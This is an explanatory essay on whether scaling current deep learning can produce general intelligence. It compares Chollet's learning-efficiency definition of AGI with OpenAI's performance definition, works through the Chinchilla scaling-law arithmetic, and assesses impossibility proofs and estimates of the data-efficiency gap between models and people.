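# Whether scaling current deep learning can produce true general intelligence or only something practically close

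## What counts as general intelligence and as scaling

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence about as broad as a person's. AI researchers and forecasters disagree about whether companies can reach it by scaling, which means using ever more computing power and data to train the kind of neural network they already build. Some think this will be enough. Others think such networks might do most paid work but still not be truly general, because they need too much data to learn each new thing and perform too poorly in situations unlike their training.

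Some of this disagreement is about words. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a large survey of AI researchers in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction. The survey's median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while its median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116, though the two questions sound almost alike. Sarma and colleagues add that much disagreement remains even when people share a definition, so agreeing on definitions won't settle the matter, but it does show which disagreements are about more than words.

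### How a current model is made

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training means adjusting them, and for a language model it starts with pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text and other data and split it into tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

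Developers track progress with the loss, the average of −log p on text outside the training set, where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token. A network that always gave the true token a probability of one tenth would have a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gave it one half would have a loss of about 0.7. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe such laws as highly predictive over a limited range and cite cases where the simple ones fail.

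In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that predicting the next token is a broader skill than it sounds. To predict text well, he says, a network has to absorb grammar and a good deal about the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things.

A pretrained model continues text but isn't yet much good at completing tasks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). They have the model attempt tasks many times, score each attempt and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people, other models or automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known one. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of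 September 2026, was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. The training run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

Models also use computing time after training. Before answering, a current model can write out its reasoning at length, trying approaches and checking them, and longer reasoning usually gives better answers on hard problems. Ordinary software around the model, often called a harness, lets it run code, search the web, operate a computer or keep notes. The harness can greatly affect performance. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

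The feature of this process that matters most for the dispute is that a model's weights stay fixed once a company releases it. The essay *Continual Learning* points out that anything the model "learns" afterwards must come through the prompt, supplied by a user or fetched by software, and is lost when the prompt overflows. Researchers call picking up a task this way in-context learning. These models mostly lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after the main training is over.

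### Two meanings of AGI

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces two ideas of machine intelligence to the founders of the field. Marvin Minsky wanted machines that perform tasks a human would need intelligence to do. John McCarthy's goal, in a later paraphrase, was machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Chollet sides with McCarthy and defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it got) and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

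On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data can produce as much skill as they like. Chollet uses the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to something else. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of such an ability. In Chollet's formal scheme, the trained program is a frozen "skill program", and the intelligence belongs to the process that made it. A released language model fits this scheme awkwardly, because it is frozen but can still learn a little within a prompt.

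It is also unclear whether pretraining should count as a model's experience or as its priors, the equivalent of what evolution gave people. Models look like extremely slow learners if pretraining counts as experience, but some look quick if it counts as priors. Chollet thinks evolution passes on very little specific knowledge, so treating pretraining as its equivalent would be generous to the models.

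For Chollet, generality is a matter of degree, best measured against the range of tasks that humans can take on. He doesn't require a system to learn everything, which people can't do either. They handle puzzles well in two dimensions, with difficulty in three and hardly at all in four. AGI in the learning sense is therefore a system that can learn any new task a person can, from about as little experience. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* mentions learning to drive in a few dozen hours as an example of how little experience people need.

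OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The system has to do many kinds of work well without someone directing each step, but the charter sets no condition on how it gained that ability. AGI in the performance sense is any system that does most cognitive or economically valuable tasks as well as people do.

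A system can pass the second test and fail the first. Suppose a company gathers several million completed tax returns, pays experts to grade a model's attempts at thousands more, and ends up with a model that beats accountants on speed and accuracy. The government then brings in a new tax. An accountant reads the guidance, works through a few cases with a colleague and is competent within a week. The model makes a mess of the new forms until the company has collected another hundred thousand examples and trained it again. If the company can afford to do this for every new form, and for most other jobs as well, its system meets OpenAI's definition. It fails Chollet's every time, because each new skill cost it thousands of times more practice than it cost the accountant. (Today's models are better than this imaginary one, since they can often read the guidance in the prompt and make a fair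 attempt.)

"Practically close" will mean a system like that, which is AGI or nearly AGI in the performance sense but not in the learning sense. How much the missing learning ability would matter depends on how much paid work is new in the way the tax forms were.

### A score for breadth

Both definitions are hard to turn into a number. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a third, an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and borrows its method from human intelligence testing. Psychologists have studied which test results rise and fall together for over a century. The leading summary of that work, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, sorts human cognition into broad abilities. The paper uses ten of them, adapts the human tests for machines and makes each ability worth up to 10 points out of 100. Graders try the tasks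 on a system and judge whether it can do them, without a fixed set of questions.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
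| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage bear most directly on the dispute. The tasks are simple, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or applying a new balance-sheet format colleagues agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, which tests whether a model can work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback alone. Users get around the memory problem by pasting whole codebases into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that is expensive and unable to handle work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

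The total mixes the two senses of AGI and gives most of its weight to performance. On a rough count, only 15 of the 100 points (memory storage, induction and adaptation) require a system to learn something new, so a model could fail all of those and still score 85. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also say that the total doesn't predict automation and that other weightings would be reasonable.

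A more basic doubt is whether a test built for people measures the same thing in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as an open question that the tests' long record with humans can't settle. The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the project still showed only these two models, so the 57% score is weak evidence about the systems people use now.

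### How people used the word in September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect (it once did, in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft) and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

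Critics objected to the vagueness. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it that way. The Swiss newspaper Blick, in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, remarked that nobody can refute a feeling, and that no figure in the launch settled whether Astra met the standard in OpenAI's own charter. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, read Brockman more charitably, as making a historical claim, like one about the first smartphone, rather than reporting a measurement. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

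Other objections concerned learning. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and learned better from it, which is close to Chollet's criterion. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, accepted the AGI label for Astra on criteria it had published a year before, but conceded that what Astra learns "dies with the run". Forrester and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were general even though they weren't very good.

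### Three readings of scaling

"Scaling" is nearly as ambiguous. In the narrow sense, it means only pretraining the same network design with more parameters and more text. Astra's results can't show that this is enough for general intelligence, because RL, reasoning time and a harness all contributed to them. Even if the gains from pretraining alone run out, scaling it together with these other methods could still produce general intelligence.

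The broadest reading of "current deep learning" includes any deep learning at all, and on that reading the optimist can hardly be wrong. Suppose somebody in 2035 invents a neural network that learns a trade from a handful of examples and remembers it. The optimist would reasonably count that as a success for deep learning, and a sceptic who had said the field needed a new method would reasonably claim to have been right.

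From here on, "scaling current methods" means using more computing power and data for pretraining, RL and reasoning time together, while gradually improving each. This intermediate reading is the one worth judging because it roughly describes what the leading companies are doing, and the two sides disagree about where that leads.

Those gradual improvements account for a large part of the growth in effective computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides about 1.5 times more computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold, mostly through many small changes. Over five years, effective computing power would grow about 740-fold with the algorithms frozen and about 180,000-fold with them improving. All these rates are uncertain, and Genewein and colleagues round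 the combined one down, but the gap is large enough that an answer can depend heavily on whether "scaling" includes better algorithms.

It is hard to decide when an improvement stops being gradual. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the remaining gaps need mostly "business-as-usual research and engineering". Yet one of those gaps is long-term memory, and the Hendrycks paper, which Adam Khoja also co-wrote, suggests filling it with a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. That could be one more component or a different way of learning. A fair rule is to call a change gradual if it makes an existing step more efficient or more effective, and new if it gives the system a kind of learning that none of the existing steps provides. By that rule, a better store of notes would be gradual, while a module that turned a few days on the job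 into lasting skill would be new, unless that ability emerged from more of the training that companies already do.

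## Theory: why more training might be enough

Scaling optimists expect even the ability to learn on the job to emerge from more of the training that companies already do. Nobody has written the definitive version of their argument, but its pieces fit together roughly as follows:

1. Putting more computing power, parameters and data into training lowers a model's loss by a predictable amount, and will go on doing so well beyond today's models.
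2. A model can't reach a very low loss on varied text by storing phrases. Past some point it has to capture whatever produced the text, including the facts people were writing about and the reasoning they did.
3. The ability to learn something new and then use it is one of the things that produced the text, so a model with a low enough loss will have it too.
4. Reinforcement learning on enough kinds of task turns these abilities into skilled action, and the skill carries over to tasks outside the training.
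5. Companies can pay for all this before the money, chips or data run out.

If all five premises hold, scaling current methods leads to AGI in the learning sense. If only the premise about learning fails, the argument still supports something practically close.

### The scaling law

The premise about loss has the best evidence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a formula to the losses:

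L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants estimated from the results.

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Text is partly unpredictable, so nobody could always know the next word, however well they understood the writer. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, which can't represent the perfect predictor even after ideal training. A sets how large this loss is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. B sets how large that loss is, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as the amount of text grows.

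The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues worked at DeepMind, which already had a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Their results implied that Gopher was too big for its computing budget. They therefore spent about the same budget on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting Chinchilla's numbers into the formula gives:

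- A/N^α = 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 = 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.0835
- B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.1632
- L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

The same sum for Gopher gives 1.993. The difference in probability is tiny. The typical (geometric mean) probability on the true next token rises from 13.6% for Gopher to 14.4% for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better on nearly everything else Hoffmann and colleagues tried.

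The constants were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and that the fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The old constants also imply using about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the original paper's other two methods recommended about 20. The new constants remove that conflict.

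| | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.348 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.366 |
| Predicted loss, Gopher | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Predicted loss, Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla's distance above the floor | 0.247 | 0.157 |

The two sets of constants give nearly the same result for Gopher, but their estimates of how much room Chinchilla had left to improve differ by more than a third. That is a good reason to trust the formula near the models it was fitted to and be much more careful far from them. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale and noticed that their trend lines curved slightly at high compute budgets.

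Deriving the exponents of this pattern from first principles is still an open problem. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) assumes that the statistical dependencies between tokens, ranked from strongest to weakest, fall off as a power law. From this he derives a law in which the scarcer resource, data or parameters, sets the loss. The Chinchilla formula is the special case where the two are in balance. This is a plausible explanation for the curve, but it leaves open why the dependencies in text would follow a power law.

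### From lower loss to intelligence

The argument linking lower loss to intelligence developed over several years. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed decades of work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of each problem into their programs, and general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly overtaken those programs. This is a good argument for pursuing methods that scale, but it doesn't show which of them leads to general intelligence, and Sutton wasn't writing about predicting text.

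In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), published soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that as a network's loss falls, it learns the easy patterns first, such as common words and then grammar. The remaining errors occur where a good guess depends on keeping track of who knows what in a story, or on seeing what follows from an argument. Correcting them barely lowers the average loss, but in his view a network can hardly do so without something like understanding.

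Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem. A good predictor makes it possible to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so that a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. By the published formula, Chinchilla needs about 2.8 bits per token, while a plain text file uses about 32 (eight bits for each of roughly four characters). This compression is possible because text has regularities, the deepest of which come from whatever generated it.

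Multiplication is a simple example. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a table of their products would take up millions of bits, while the method for multiplying fits in a few lines. A network with limited parameters predicts many invoices and physics exercises better if it uses those parameters to store the method rather than the table.

The argument is most ambitious when it applies the same reasoning to learning itself. A textbook may introduce its own notation and use it for 300 pages, or a rulebook may describe a new game and then walk through a match. Memorising other documents doesn't help much with the later pages, so a network can predict them well only if it picks up the notation or rules from the earlier ones. Pretraining therefore favours networks that learn quickly within a document. Optimists can point to in-context learning as the result, since GPT-3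 can pick up tasks from a few examples in its prompt even though nobody designed it specifically to do so.

The most recent statement of this view is *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI (2026). It describes current AI as mostly training a compressor on a very large body of data and then drawing out the abilities it has acquired. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and it represents the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between, which is about seven for Chinchilla. Pachocki reports that new abilities, from fluent conversation to research mathematics, kept appearing as the loss of OpenAI's models fell, and he expects more as it falls further. Outsiders can't check the losses because they come from OpenAI's private code, and he chose the milestones after the fact.

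The weakest part of the compression argument is the claim that a model must learn how people produce text in order to predict it well. A perfect predictor would have to capture everything about that process, but a model whose loss is above the minimum only has to capture some of it. Two networks could have the same loss even if one used the real method for multiplication and the other used a patchwork of shortcuts that covered the common cases. The patchwork would fail on unusual problems, but these failures might never show up in the loss, because developers measure it on text similar to the training text. Optimists reply that shortcuts lose their advantage once the text is varied enough, since a patchwork that covers everything takes more parameters than the method does. That is plausible for multiplication, but nobody knows how much text is enough for scientific judgement or learning a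 trade.

### Extending the argument to reinforcement learning

Most text records finished work. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a repair manual doesn't show someone getting the repair wrong and trying again. A model trained to predict such text might therefore encode a lot of knowledge and still be bad at long tasks, which is why optimists rely heavily on reinforcement learning in their argument.

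People who think more training might be enough reason by analogy with language. Researchers once built separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions, each with its own training data. Later, networks trained on very broad text could do all of these passably without training for any of them. Reinforcement learning may also produce general skills if the training is broad enough. A model that practises only programming puzzles may learn little more than how to solve programming puzzles. But if it practises thousands of unrelated tasks, no single trick would score well on all of them, and the model would do best by acquiring habits that help with almost anything, such as checking its work, abandoning a bad plan or trying out an unfamiliar tool before relying on it.

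Optimists differ about what RL contributes. Pachocki treats it mainly as a way to elicit abilities that pretraining has already created. That would explain why skills carry over, since they were general before RL started, but it would also mean that pretraining limits what RL can achieve. Others want RL to add something new. Genewein and colleagues suggest that once good text runs short, models might train on data from their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This would help only if models can learn things from acting that they couldn't learn from reading.

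The analogy is also weaker in practice, because billions of people had already produced varied writing for their own reasons, whereas somebody has to build each RL task and a way to score it. Much valuable work can't be scored quickly. For example, it takes years to find out whether a hiring decision was good. The scaling law doesn't address this problem either, as it has no term for the variety of tasks. The best test of whether RL skills carry over is how models handle problems unlike those they practised on.

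### What a falling loss leaves open

Even if the loss keeps falling as predicted, it is a poor guide to which abilities will appear, because a model can gain or fail to gain a skill without visibly changing the loss curve. If one token in every 100,000 depends on a rare skill, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% probability on those tokens to giving it 99%, its average loss drops by less than 0.00005. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is over a thousand times larger.

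Chinchilla's results were uneven in this way. It beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues also report that it did worse on 4 of 62 tasks in another collection, including one on mathematical induction. The MMLU drops may be mostly noise, since both models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing in those subjects. Still, if the compression argument is right, one would hope for steady gains in reasoning especially.

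Pachocki accepts that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, but he sees no need to predict them individually, because big improvements in loss have kept bringing new ones. He also points out that the loss doesn't reflect all progress, since step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering it. This seems a fair answer to someone who thinks progress is about to stop, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a particular ability will stay missing. Continual learning is the obvious candidate, because developers measure the loss of a model whose weights no longer change. A model could in principle reach the lowest possible loss and still forget everything it learned the day before.

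Nobody knows where the floor is, which is a problem for the theory. Besiroglu and colleagues moved the estimate of E from 1.69 to 1.82 using part of the same data, a shift nearly as large as the distance they think Chinchilla's loss still had to fall. If current models are already close to the floor for their data, the loss can't fall much further. Pachocki replies that each small gain near the floor will correspond to a larger leap in intelligence, because only the hardest predictions are left. Gwern's reasoning supports this, but some of what is left, such as the exact wording of a footer, may be hard to predict for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Pachocki's reply also makes the theory difficult to test. Any fall in loss would count as progress, and a slow fall possibly as greater progress, so a test would need evidence other than the loss.

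The computing power needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. To halve both of Chinchilla's penalty terms with the published constants, a developer would need 7.7 times the parameters and 12 times the data, or about 90 times the computing power. With the re-estimated constants, it is about 50 times. Halving the terms again would multiply the computing power by another 50 to 90, and the data requirement may become impractical to meet before the computing requirement does.

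Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, makes this objection using test scores. He fits a curve to results on a harder version of MMLU and concludes that a tenfold increase in computing power will soon add only a point or two. The curve uses data from only two models. More importantly, scores on any test with a maximum of 100 have to flatten near the top, so the flattening is weak evidence about the models themselves.

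Optimists' first reply to the concern about computing requirements is that the inputs have been growing exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, and at that rate a 50- to 90-fold increase takes about two years. If companies stopped raising their spending and relied on better chips and algorithms alone, it would take about three. These figures are rough, since better algorithms would also change the constants, and it isn't clear how long either rate can last.

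The other reply is that a small improvement in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of the steps in a task. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of work it can do. This arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't recover from them, and it's an open question whether error rates on real tasks fall in step with loss. Still, it explains how a slow decline in loss could look like fast progress to a customer.

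### Attempts to prove it impossible

Some researchers have instead tried to prove that scaling can't work. In the most ambitious attempt, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

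The proof concerns an idealised engineer who can sample as many pairs as needed, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. From these, the engineer has to find a program below a certain length that chooses acceptable behaviour in new situations. The program only needs to do slightly better than random guessing, and the engineer only needs to find it a reasonable fraction of the time. If even this task is intractable, building AGI from human data surely is too.

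To show that it is, Van Rooij and colleagues start from a puzzle that computer scientists already consider intractable. Someone receives sample inputs labeled yes or no and must decide which of two cases holds: either a short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The engineer's learning method, if it existed, would solve this easily, because if it found a program that beat chance on the samples, the first case would have to hold. Since the puzzle is intractable, the learning method can't exist.

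Guerzhoy (2024) found the gap in the argument in a reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, which the same journal later published. The puzzle can use samples from any source that a fast program could imitate, so the argument only rules out a learning method that succeeds on all such sources. Building AGI requires a method that succeeds on one of them, human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. For example, a record of human chess moves has to fit the rules of chess.

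Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labelling the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell light images from dark ones. Given standard assumptions about which problems are hard, the proof does establish that there are some sources no efficient learner can learn. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, and a good cryptographic scheme is one such source.

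One possible repair to the proof is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones, so human behaviour contains unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then their intermediate steps could be part of the data, which may make learning much easier. No model can predict a message encrypted with a secret key it has never seen, but this doesn't seem to bear on whether a model could be intelligent. Nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable from data either, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it is.

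Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that every language model must sometimes give false answers. In their first theorem, they list all possible models and questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The argument is valid, but it assumes that one may define the truth by contradicting the models, and the correct answers to real questions aren't determined that way.

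The next result uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it in every case, so any language model must get infinitely many cases wrong. But this limit applies to every computer program, so it doesn't distinguish language models from AGI, or from people if brains compute.

The theorem about facts is more practical. Mohsin and colleagues imagine a large number of yes-or-no facts, each settled as if by an independent coin toss. The facts follow no pattern, so a model has to see examples of every one, and the number of examples it needs grows slightly faster than the number of facts. This is a real limit on memorising things like obscure dates, though a person without reference books would do no better. The theorem also assumes that the facts have no structure and that the model can't look anything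 up.

Majumdar's ceiling on reliability, by contrast, depends on the model's input. He defines it as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes. Suppose a clerk must choose among 16 equally likely tax codes, and a customer's letter narrows them down to four. The letter has removed two of the four bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is one half. No model that sees only the letter can exceed that ceiling, however large it is, and neither can the clerk unless she gets more information from the customer. Majumdar separates gaps that more information would close from those that are matters of taste, and he finds no ceiling below 100% for formal proofs or fully specified code. His theorem assumes that the model can't obtain the missing information, so it applies less as models become able to search, ask questions and run tests.

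These results limit either every possible system or any system that lacks enough information, so they would apply to AGI in either sense too. There is also a general reason to doubt the broadest impossibility claims. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) notes that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human language. If that were intractable, either we are the result of an astronomically unlikely accident, or the widely held view that hard computing problems are as hard as they look is wrong. The argument is persuasive for anyone who thinks people are entirely physical, but it shows only that some process can produce intelligence. Evolution followed by a childhood may not have much in common with pretraining on text.

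Guerzhoy also sorts the better-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve, and a surprising number concern learning from data. Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that language models lack a world model, an internal picture of how things behave that they could use to predict the results of actions. A large enough network could very probably represent one, but it is unclear whether it can learn one from the amount and kind of data that developers can give it, and no theorem so far settles the question.

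## Theory: how much data efficiency scale can buy

Larger networks learn more from each token, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that scaling up language models would fall far short of making them as data-efficient as people. He thinks people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than current models, while the standard scaling law implies that even an infinitely large network would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten.

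### Counting the data

Patel estimates that a person takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 280 million tokens, but the difference hardly matters here.

Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with 200 million for a person. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. He calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* lists some leading open models, with training sets of about 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3.1) to 40 trillion (Llama 4 Scout), or 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person.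 Other reasonable choices, such as stopping the count at age 12, change the ratio by a factor of two or three, which makes little difference to an argument about a gap this large.

A fairer objection is that models and people learn different things. A frontier model has learned dozens of languages and something about nearly every profession, so much of its training text went toward breadth that no person has. Patel replies that models still learn slowly when a company wants to add one more skill. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and grading rules. In reinforcement learning, a model may also attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

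### The limit, step by step

In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for limited model size N is P = A/N^α, and the penalty for limited data D is Q = B/D^β. A model is compute-optimal if no other split of the same computing power between size and data would give a lower loss. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data.

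1. That 1% change lowers P by about α% of its value and raises Q by about β% of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel, so αP = βQ, or P = (β/α)Q.
2. The model's total distance above the floor is therefore P + Q = (1 + β/α)Q.
3. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. P shrinks to zero, and the loss stays the same if the data penalty rises from Q to (1 + β/α)Q.
4. Using r times less data multiplies the data penalty by r^β. Setting r^β = 1 + β/α gives r = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

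With the published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.824^3.571, or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimated exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give 2.052^2.734, or about 7.1. Patel's "factor of ~10" is a fair rounding of either.

With the re-estimated constants, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to match the loss that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion. That is still over 900 times what a person takes in. Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in size. Compared with a compute-optimal model, a network ten times larger needs 3.5 times less data, one 100 times larger needs 5.3 times less, and one 1,000 times larger needs 6.3 times less but uses about 160 times as much compute.

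Patel says different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and he is right for any constants close to the measured ones. When α and β are equal, the limit is 2^(1/β). The limit would reach 50,000, the bottom of his range for frontier models, only if both exponents were about 0.06, and no fit to real training runs comes close to that.

### How far to trust the formula

Patel's reasoning depends on the two penalties adding up independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, show that they don't quite do so. The additive formula predicts well in the middle of the range and worse at the edges, where a network is very large or very small for its data, and the derivation above goes far past one of those edges. Their alternative raises the sum of the penalties to a power k before adding the floor:

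L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The same algebra still works after this change. Keeping the loss constant still means keeping the sum in brackets constant, and the condition for a compute-optimal model is unchanged, so k drops out and only the exponents matter. Videau and colleagues fitted both forms to Farseer, a published set of 404 training runs, and SK-Grid, their own set of 134, which includes runs on as few as 316 million tokens, not far above a person's total. Putting their exponents into the expression for r gives limits from under 3 to about 14.

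| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Additive form, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Coupled form, Farseer | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Additive form, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Coupled form, SK-Grid | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

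The coupled form predicts the held-out runs better than the additive form on both sets, and its limit is lower on both. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the two forms do about equally well.

The formula fits five of the Chinchilla runs badly because their loss was so high. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't explain these runs and left them out of their main fit. If the runs are typical of huge networks trained on very little text, the true limit is lower than the formula suggests.

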